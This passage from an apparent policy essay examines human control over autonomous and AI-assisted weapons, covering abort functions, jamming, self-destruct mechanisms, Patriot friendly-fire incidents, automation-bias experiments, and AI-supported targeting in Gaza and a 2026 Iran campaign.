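Another part of Article 57 largely removes this incentive, because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. The ICRC infers that a commander with two autonomous weapons available, only one of which allows rapid intervention, may have to use that one. According to Quéguiner's account of the duty to verify targets, an armed force does not have to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. By the same reasoning, an army without data links could still fight lawfully, but an army that has them would need a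 good reason to launch weapons without them.

The ICRC argues that designers must enable users to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, so that users can meet their duty to cancel unlawful attacks. The argument is strongest for weapons that search for targets for hours. The ICRC regards an attack as beginning when a human activates the weapon, so the duty to cancel applies throughout the search. The argument has little more force for a weapon that strikes within seconds than for a shell, because the user has almost no time to intervene.

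The article does not specify who must cancel an attack, which also leaves open whether a human must do it. Some lawyers deny that the rules on precautions require human judgement in targeting at all. On their view, a munition that recognised a red cross on a roof and turned away might satisfy the rule without human involvement. The ICRC replies that such technical features do not in themselves fulfil the user's duty, although they matter when a commander chooses between weapons.

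Article 57 therefore supports a preference for weapons that people can stop, but not a general ban on weapons that nobody can recall. The preference is stronger the longer a weapon operates and the easier it would be to give it a communications link.

### The thrown rock

Horowitz and Scharre object that ICRAC's demand for "rapid suspension or abortion" would outlaw weapons that hardly anyone considers unacceptable. They argue that projectiles have, by nature, been impossible to call back ever since a human first threw a rock in anger. Arrows, shells, unguided bombs and many missiles cannot be called back either. Scharre already warned in his 2014 article that a strict interpretation would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult".

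They also believe that such a requirement does not capture what is new about autonomous weapons. If people have never been able to recall a weapon, the lack of that ability cannot distinguish an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy from a howitzer.

The objection succeeds against a rule that covers every weapon. But Horowitz and Scharre overstate their case when they also claim that requirements to abort or retarget a weapon after launch "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare". Scharre himself noted in 2014 that many next-generation munitions had a communications link so that people could retarget them in flight. Israel had followed the Harpy with the Harop, which keeps a person in the loop when it selects and strikes a target. The developers of LOCAAS, an American munition designed in the 1990s to search a wide area by itself, had also put a person in the loop in the newer version.

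Armed forces had practical reasons for these links. A person in contact with a munition can keep it from hitting friendly troops or civilians, and from wasting an expensive warhead when there is no target. The US Navy had already learned how hard it was to use a searching weapon without good information. In the 1980s it deployed an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could look for Soviet ships over the horizon, then withdrew it in the 1990s. Scharre cites anecdotal reports from navy officers that the doctrine for using it had never been clear. The navy's ships had no good way to locate Soviet vessels, so their officers would not have known where to fire.

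### Flight time, search time and the number of targets

Supporters of an abort requirement can accept that nobody needs to recall a thrown rock and still ask for a way to stop a weapon that searches for targets. Scharre's own example of the American sensor-fuzed weapon helps show why. The weapon scatters small "skeets" over a group of vehicles, and each skeet fires a charge at a hot vehicle below it. Nobody can recall the skeets, but the pilot has seen the group and chosen to attack it. The flight is so short that the weapon would be difficult to use any other way.

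Some air-to-air missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so pilots use tactics to ensure that only the aircraft they intend to hit are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The Harpy's seeker may work much like that of an ordinary anti-radar missile. But the Harpy flies for longer and probably searches a wider area, so the person who launches it doesn't know which radars it will find. An abort function would give that person a chance to consider the radar once the Harpy had found it.

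The number of targets matters for a different reason. The crew of a Phalanx can't call back its bullets, but they can stop the gun before it fires at another target. Horowitz and Scharre themselves count this ability as part of human control over such defences. A requirement to be able to stop an attack could therefore apply to the search for targets and the intervals between strikes, but not to individual projectiles, so it would not affect the catapult.

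### A budget of 17 seconds

Suppose an operator watching a live feed needs nine seconds to notice that a bus has arrived, six to decide that the attack must stop and two to send the abort command. If the munition is 60 seconds from impact when the bus appears, the command arrives with 43 seconds to spare, which should be enough for the munition to turn away. If it is ten seconds from impact, the command arrives seven seconds after the explosion.

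Better equipment would not always let the operator stop an attack in time. If an alert cut the time for noticing the bus from nine seconds to three, the total would fall to 11 seconds, which is still one second too long to stop the munition that is ten seconds away.

The budget also shows why recall matters much more for some weapons than for others. In the earlier example, civilians arrive at the site once every two hours on average. The table gives the chance that at least one civilian is there at impact, assuming that those who arrive stay.

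| Time from the last check before launch to impact | Nobody can stop the weapon | An operator watches and can abort with 17 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 0.2% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 0.2% |

An abort function would barely change the risk from a shell that lands after 30 seconds, but it would remove nearly all the risk from a munition that strikes after six hours. This difference is the best answer to the example of the thrown rock, because it explains why being unable to recall a weapon can be harmless in one case and serious in another.

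The figures in the last column are optimistic because they assume that the link always works and that the operator never misses an arrival. If the abort failed in one in five launches, the risk after six hours would rise to about 19%.

An operator supervising several munitions quickly runs out of time to intervene. If ten munitions approach different targets within the same minute, an operator who deals with them one at a time can intervene in only three of the strikes. A single command to abort all ten would be faster, but it would also cancel the strikes that were still lawful.

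The same arithmetic applies to switching off a faulty system. If the operator needs 17 seconds from the first shot to shut it down, a system that fires at a wrong target every five seconds will have fired four times, and one that fires every 30 seconds will have fired only once.

### Intervention by a process or another machine

Ten seconds is too short for this operator but a long time for a computer. Roff and Moyes allowed for this difference in 2016 when they asked for "timely intervention by either another system, process, or human". They thought "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, the context and how much inadvertent harm might result.

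A process could stop an attack, such as a rule that a search ends unless a commander renews it every half hour. Another system could also stop it, such as a separate computer that blocks the strike if it detects people near the target. This computer might save someone who appears five seconds before impact, when no human could help. It would do less for moral responsibility, because no person would weigh that particular strike. A second program trained on similar images might also make the same mistake as the first.

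Roff and Moyes tied intervention to accountability. They wanted people to be able to intervene and, if nobody did, they wanted investigators to be able to identify who should have. An automatic block would meet this condition only if somebody were responsible for its design and for deciding to rely on it.

Roff later denied, partly on historical grounds, that meaningful human control ever meant physical control. In her 2024 article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she argued that nobody has had absolute physical control over any weapon after its release, from slings and longbows to nuclear weapons. She saw control mainly as a matter of authority and drew on two terms from American military doctrine. Positive control is the assurance that forces will carry out authorised orders, and negative control is the prevention of unauthorised use.

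Roff is right about absolute control, but ICRAC asked only for a means of stopping an attack. The power to make a munition break off is limited, but it could matter a great deal to someone who has just walked into the building. Roff's own idea of negative control gives some support to an abort function. If a commander withdraws permission during a six-hour search, any later strike is unauthorised, and preventing it requires either a way to communicate with the weapon or a limit that ends the search.

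### Jamming and the final approach in Ukraine

An abort command sent by radio works only if the enemy doesn't block it. Russian and Ukrainian forces routinely jam each other's drones, and an operator who loses the link on the final approach can no longer steer. This gives both sides a reason to build drones that can finish the approach on their own. Bode cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that some loitering munitions used by Ukraine strike without a person's approval during the last part of the flight. She does not estimate how many work this way.

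The effect on human control depends on whether the operator or the drone chose the target. An operator may pick out a vehicle on the screen and have the drone follow it after the link fails. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a target defined beforehand. If the drone instead searches for a vehicle and selects one itself, it is an autonomous weapon system. In both cases, the operator can no longer abort the attack once the link fails.

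Autonomy and the inability to stop a weapon are therefore separate problems. The operator of a locked-on drone has chosen its target but cannot call off the attack. A Phalanx crew can stop the gun, even though it chooses none of the individual targets.

The effect of losing the link also depends on how far the drone is from the target when the link fails. If a drone flies at 30 metres per second, a supervisor who needs 17 seconds to intervene must start when it is at least 510 metres from the target. Losing the link at 300 metres therefore makes no difference to that supervisor, while losing it at 1,800 metres removes 43 seconds in which the supervisor could have started a successful abort. A pilot who steers the drone by hand might react within a second or two, and would lose a real chance to swerve away even at 300 metres.

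Scharre wrote in 2014 that when jamming cuts communication with an unmanned vehicle, its owners can restrict it to fixed targets that people have already selected, much as they do with a cruise missile. They can also let it hunt for targets of opportunity or fire in self-defence, which would make it an autonomous weapon and require great trust in its software. Following a moving vehicle that an operator has selected falls between these options, because a person has chosen the target but the software must not confuse it with another vehicle when smoke or trees briefly hide it.

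A rule requiring a working link until impact would forbid such drones wherever the enemy jams effectively. It would also let a defender make an attacker's weapons unlawful by turning on a jammer, which no army at war is likely to accept. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by using a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, but the cable's length limits their range.

A more realistic rule would require a link where one is feasible and make commanders plan for its loss. A commander who expects jamming over the last two kilometres cannot count the ability to abort there as a precaution, and has to judge the attack as if nobody could stop it over that distance.

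### Ending the flight when contact is lost

Designers can decide in advance what a munition will do when it loses contact. It might continue, return home, circle until the link recovers, or end its mission by exploding or making its warhead harmless. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that users cannot monitor and deactivate to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism. It also wants a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for.

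States have accepted a similar safeguard before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts from its ban some weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Among other conditions, each submunition must be able to detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

Self-termination prevents a munition from searching indefinitely after its operator has lost contact. But if every lost link ends an attack, an enemy can use a jammer to defeat a whole group of munitions without hitting any of them. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming will be tempted to disable the mechanism.

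Having a munition wait before aborting its attack when it loses contact with its operator could waste fewer munitions, since many interruptions are short. But during a 20-second delay, a drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover 600 metres with nobody able to stop it. Shortening the delay would leave civilians exposed for less time but waste more munitions.

A mechanism that destroys or deactivates a munition when it loses contact can itself be dangerous. A munition that explodes in the air may injure people below, while one that only deactivates may leave a warhead for children to find or for the enemy to reuse. If 500 munitions lost contact and the mechanism failed in 2% of them, ten would remain live.

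Loss of contact triggers self-termination, regardless of what is happening at the target. A munition may therefore abandon a strike that is still lawful, and one with a perfect link may hit a bus because its operator looked away. Self-termination can partly replace the power to switch a weapon off, but not the judgement that a particular attack should stop.

Commanders could decide how a munition responds to a lost link based on the target and its surroundings. A munition following a warship in empty sea could reasonably continue, because little is likely to change there. A munition still searching near a town should end its mission, even if that means losing an expensive weapon to a cheap jammer.

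## How well people supervise automated weapons in practice

The example of an operator who needed 17 seconds to stop a munition assumed that the operator was watching the screen, understood it and was willing to overrule the machine. In 2003, a real crew had about a minute and still shot down a friendly aircraft.

### Two aircraft over Iraq

A Patriot air-defence system detects an object by radar, classifies it by computer and shows the result to its crew on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it.

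On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The equipment to connect them to the wider airspace picture had not yet arrived from the United States. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The ministry's investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

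Commanders responded by leaving Patriot units in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once.

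The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile was expected to be and switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

The operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An army board of inquiry decided that the operators had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft, since to them the system appeared to be shooting at a missile, as it was supposed to.

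### What Hawley concluded

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the shootdowns, the general who ran the army's air-defence school asked the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The accidents did not surprise Hawley, who had warned about this kind of failure in a 1992 paper. A member of the army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

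Part of the trouble was the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. Then Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the army came to trust it. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, the army then gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

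Friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq in 2003 that even a rare identification error could make many of Patriot's missile warnings false. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks in the campaign. If Patriot had misidentified one in 10,000 of those flights as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. This error rate is invented, and many flights never came near a battery. But a crew that had learned to trust a system with 99.99% accuracy could still have been wrong to trust its alarms. Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft.

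Hawley concludes that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works and then taking over on the rare occasions when it fails. They lose track of the situation, and over the years they lose the skills they would need to take over. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. American air defences had been required to have "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley found that developers and commanders considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

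Hawley wants to keep automatic modes. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, a crew that insisted on checking every shot would be overwhelmed, so distrusting the machine can also be fatal. He wants crews who know from experience when to trust it. Hawley judges the army partly on advice of his that it ignored, but the two shootdowns fit his account closely, and the second happened under a rule intended to give people more control.

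### Whether practice has lowered the standard

The mere presence of a person may gradually become accepted as human control. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines this possibility in air defence systems, which the study chose because so many armed forces already use them. A summary by the study's co-publisher, Drone Wars UK (*Meaning-less human control*, 2021), cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems. They also studied well-known failures: the Patriot shootdowns, the Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

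Researchers have concluded that decades of developing, testing and using air defence systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. As engineers automated more tasks, the operator's job shrank to watching a screen and approving or vetoing what appeared on it, often within seconds. No government announced a lower standard, but each new system made the previous compromise look normal, and diplomats now cite air defences as examples of control that works.

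Horowitz and Scharre took the lack of controversy over these weapons as their starting point. If Bode and Watts are right, it shows only that people have got used to the weapons.

The study's cases show that a person at the console often lacks the time, information or understanding to exercise much control. They are weaker evidence that control has declined, because the study chose notorious failures and did not measure how much control earlier crews had. A gunner in 1943 who shot at a silhouette in cloud may have known almost nothing about the target, even if he understood the gun perfectly. Automation also wasn't the main cause in every case. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, misread accurate data. Still, today's practice could be a poor precedent even if crews never had strong control in the past.

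### Fast and slow thinking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and founder of ICRAC, explained in *Staying in the Loop* (2016) why supervising a weapon makes both errors more likely. He used a distinction from psychology between automatic and deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and effortless, and people use it to catch a ball or recognise a face. Deliberate reasoning is slow, takes effort and depends on a limited working memory, so stress or a second task easily disrupts it. A person has to reason deliberately to ask whether an attack is necessary or whether the evidence could mean something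 else.

According to Sharkey, people who reason automatically ignore ambiguity and suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, tend to believe and confirm what they are told, and consider only the evidence in front of them. An operator who reasons this way sees a symbol for an incoming missile and doesn't question whether the missile is real. The operator also doesn't think about missing evidence, such as a radio call nobody made or a satellite photograph nobody updated.

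He therefore preferred having a person choose among possible targets to having them approve or veto the machine's choice. Choosing requires comparing the targets, which takes some deliberation, whereas a person can approve a target without thinking. A veto with a time limit requires even less of them. The account is persuasive, although experienced people also make good fast judgements. Stanislav Petrov's gut feeling in 1983 is hard to reconcile with the view that good judgement depends entirely on deliberate reasoning.

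### What experiments have found

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

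In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to military decisions, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected people's responses. The study is the broadest of its kind, but its participants were members of the public, and most had nothing at stake in identifying the aircraft correctly.

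In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants saw images of possible targets, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Because the advice was random, it gave them no good reason to reverse, even when doing so happened to produce the right answer. But the participants didn't know it was random, and deferring to a partner who seems competent can be sensible for someone who saw the target poorly.

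Salatino and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI advice sways military cadets in *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*. The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be hurt. They decided without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking and with one that favoured restraint. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice influenced their decisions, so a cautious adviser can make people more cautious. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when either AI was involved, which should most trouble anyone who values human control mainly for moral responsibility.

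These experiments show that the bias exists among students, the public and cadets. None of them reproduces the fatigue of a long night shift or the pressure of a commander demanding more targets, so they can't be used to estimate how often a trained targeting officer would approve a bad strike.

### Lavender

People who approve long lists of targets recommended by software work in some of the worst conditions for deliberate reasoning. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system named Lavender. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people.

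According to these sources, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about 90% were correct and then allowed its staff to rely on the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days.

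If the 10% error rate was accurate and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Checking the target's sex would catch a few of these errors, such as when a militant had given his phone to his wife, but it would miss a man who shared a militant's name or a civil defence worker whose pattern of phone calls resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must independently examine each target to verify that the target meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules.

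The two accounts disagree more about what people did than about what they were supposed to do. A directive may require an independent examination, but an officer under pressure may still spend only 20 seconds on it. The sources were six anonymous officers, who cannot speak for every unit. Israel could settle the matter by publishing how long its reviews took and how many recommendations its analysts rejected, but it has not done so. A rejection rate close to zero would suggest that the reviews were cursory, since the machine was reportedly wrong on one name in ten.

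### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software built by the American company Palantir. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in the campaign.

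Maven is a decision-support system and does not fire weapons. In Iran it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. People approved the strikes, so in the usual terminology a human was in the loop throughout.

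At about 10:45 that morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, puts the toll at at least 157, and Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes satellite images showing that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances had been opened and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

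People had chances to catch the error. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but investigators found that colleagues missed it because the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. A CNN report carried by KEYT said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says those warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

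How much the AI contributed is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. By September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) had reported that Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed, along with old intelligence and images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

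These statements may all be true. A person or an old database could have supplied the wrong label, software could have passed it on as designed, and officers could have trusted the result because it came in a polished list of targets. Only the Pentagon's findings could show which of these mattered most. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. An official said in a report carried by Egypt Independent that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

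Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a strike before Minab that raised similar questions. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press and blew off a third man's arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. If his account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged what its presence meant.

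### Eighty-six seconds

If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets for approval one at a time over 24 hours, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer per target.

| Teams approving targets in parallel | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review intelligence. He gave no figure, and the calculation can't produce one because nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were. It also assumes that the teams did all the reviewing on the day of the strikes, although armed forces usually prepare the opening targets of a war long in advance. Ten teams working eight hours a day for the preceding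 60 days could have spent almost five hours on each target.

Even when the final approval is short, someone may already have thought about the target, as the F-16 pilot's mission showed. It matters whether anyone had checked the target recently. Five minutes with a current file may be more useful than five hours with one whose newest photograph is several years old.

The commanders who overrode the warnings about Minab had the 86 seconds needed to read them, but lacked the time or the will to verify hundreds of old files again, as the warnings required. If each check had taken an analyst 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would have taken about 333 hours, or 24 hours of work by 14 analysts. This would have cost little compared with the strikes, so the decision to skip the checks looks more like a choice about priorities than a result of limited human speed.

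### What helps, and by how much

Armed forces usually respond to such failures with more training. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A trained officer may therefore become better at rejecting a bad recommendation but no better at noticing what the machine left out. People working in pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

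After 2003, the US Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the army's most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But similar incidents occurred in later tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Hawley wants longer training with difficult, unfamiliar cases, and he wants crews to stay in the job long enough to become experts. The army had not fully adopted either change when he wrote.

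Another option is to make people slow down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's advice on changing the ingredients of a meal. Some participants had to decide for themselves first, and others had to wait for the advice. Compared with explanations alone, these measures reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective designs least. Officers would probably dislike them too. Keeping the Patriot launchers on standby also forced a delay, but it failed because the person who ended the delay didn't understand what would happen next. A delay helps only if the reviewer has something to check and can still say no afterward.

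The best evidence from a military setting concerns workload. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. A commander could use this threshold to limit how many targets each team reviews. A team that needs 20 minutes per target and is busy for at most 70% of the day can review about 50 targets in 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would require 20 teams, and fewer teams would need longer. However, the threshold comes from one simulation, and reviewing intelligence files is different work from redirecting missiles,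 so an armed force would have to measure its own limit.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports Article 36's inclusion of accountability in its definition, despite critics' objection that accountability comes too late to matter. Accountability would have less effect in an army whose officers expected investigators' findings to stay secret.

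For Minab, a simpler remedy than any of these might have worked better: software that blocks a target from going forward for approval until someone has checked a recent image of it. The alerts apparently existed but allowed commanders to proceed. No experiment has measured what such a block would achieve in a real campaign, and officers in a hurry might confirm the check without looking. But they would have to record that they had looked, and investigators could later verify that record. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features of this kind and so don't get them. Palantir has since noticed the demand, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians.

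### People without machines also make mistakes

Defenders of automated targeting can point to a long record of human error. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Vincennes had no AI on board when it killed 290 people. War on the Rocks went further, noting that having a human in the loop is sometimes worse than having none, for example when a ship has to defend itself at superhuman speed.

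Human judgement is not safe by default, but this does not show that machines now do better. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the current version may be much better. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased after its introduction, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. This does not prove that the AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

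Greater accuracy might not reduce the number of civilian deaths if AI also increases the number of strikes. For example, if people working alone approve 100 strikes in a day and get 4% wrong, while people with AI approve 1,000 and get 2% wrong, the error rate halves but the number of mistaken strikes rises from four to 20. A faster campaign also might not shorten the war, although an army could argue that it would. In Iran, the campaign had reached 13,000 targets after a month, but the fighting was still going on nine months after the first strikes.

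Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing procedures can make those mistakes faster. An armed force that investigated a random sample of its strikes, including those that seemed to go well, could compare its error rates with and without AI. Hudson wants to go further and require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would not have prevented the harm to the children in Minab, but it could have applied before most of the strikes that followed.

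## Limits set before launch

Commanders can control part of what a weapon does by deciding beforehand what it may strike, where, for how long and how many times. In Kwik's framework, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, this is control of the context. A timer that ends a munition's search after half an hour, for example, does not depend on an operator staying alert through a long night. Such limits can make mistakes rarer and stop one fault from causing dozens of them, but they can't correct a mistake already under way.

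### Three kinds of limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), divides the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three groups.

Limits on the weapon restrict the type of target, the area and duration of the search, and the size and number of the warheads. They also include fail-safes, which end the mission if the weapon malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.

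Limits on the surroundings keep civilians and the weapon apart. A commander can choose an empty stretch of desert, declare a zone that civilian ships must avoid, or put up fences and warning signs.

Limits on the interaction between person and machine determine who watches the weapon, what they see, and which of its actions they can approve, veto or stop. People use these powers during the attack, but the data link, screen and staff must be in place beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Four munitions with one warhead each would need nine people, so an armed force that bought them to save staff would not get the savings it expected.

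Together, these limits should give users "reasonable certainty" about what the weapon will do in a particular place, while leaving the decision to use force to their own judgement. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, specialists applied the limits to realistic fictional operations on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every operation, though most would probably need limits of each kind.

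Where one kind of limit is weak, the others have to be stricter. For instance, if the enemy is likely to jam the data link, the commander needs a narrower choice of targets or a reliable fail-safe. Boulanin and colleagues thought that weapons aimed at people would probably always need human supervision, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. A weapon that attacks only objects might not need supervision in a few narrow cases.

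### A gun, a munition and a mine

| | Phalanx gun | Original Harpy | Naval mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on the weapon** | Fires only at objects that meet conditions the crew has set | Attacks only air-defence radars in a chosen area; has one warhead | Explodes only when it detects a certain type of ship; stays where its crew laid it |
| **Limits on the surroundings** | The crew can warn civilian ships and aircraft to keep away | Almost none, because the enemy holds the area | The navy can declare a danger zone and warn shipping |
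| **Person and machine** | The crew watches and can switch the gun off | Nobody can override it after launch | Nobody supervises it after laying |

Phalanx combines all three kinds of limit, which helps explain why it causes so little controversy. A missile approaching a ship also has a speed and course that few civilian objects share, so the crew can define the target precisely by properties that radar can measure.

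People who launch a Harpy depend almost entirely on limits built into the weapon. Its target profile, the set of measurable features that triggers a strike, is fairly narrow because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But the signal doesn't show whether the radar is in an empty field or beside a block of flats.

The users of a naval mine know where it is but not when it will explode. Even if its target profile fits only one class of warship, a mine that stays active for months could sink such a ship after a truce has begun. The users therefore need to limit how long the mine stays active as well as what it attacks.

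Landmines show how limits on a weapon's surroundings can fail. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies put up signs and fenced off minefields. But a fence protects people only while someone maintains it, and a mine can outlast it by decades. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the signs and fences were ineffective at reducing the danger to civilians, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

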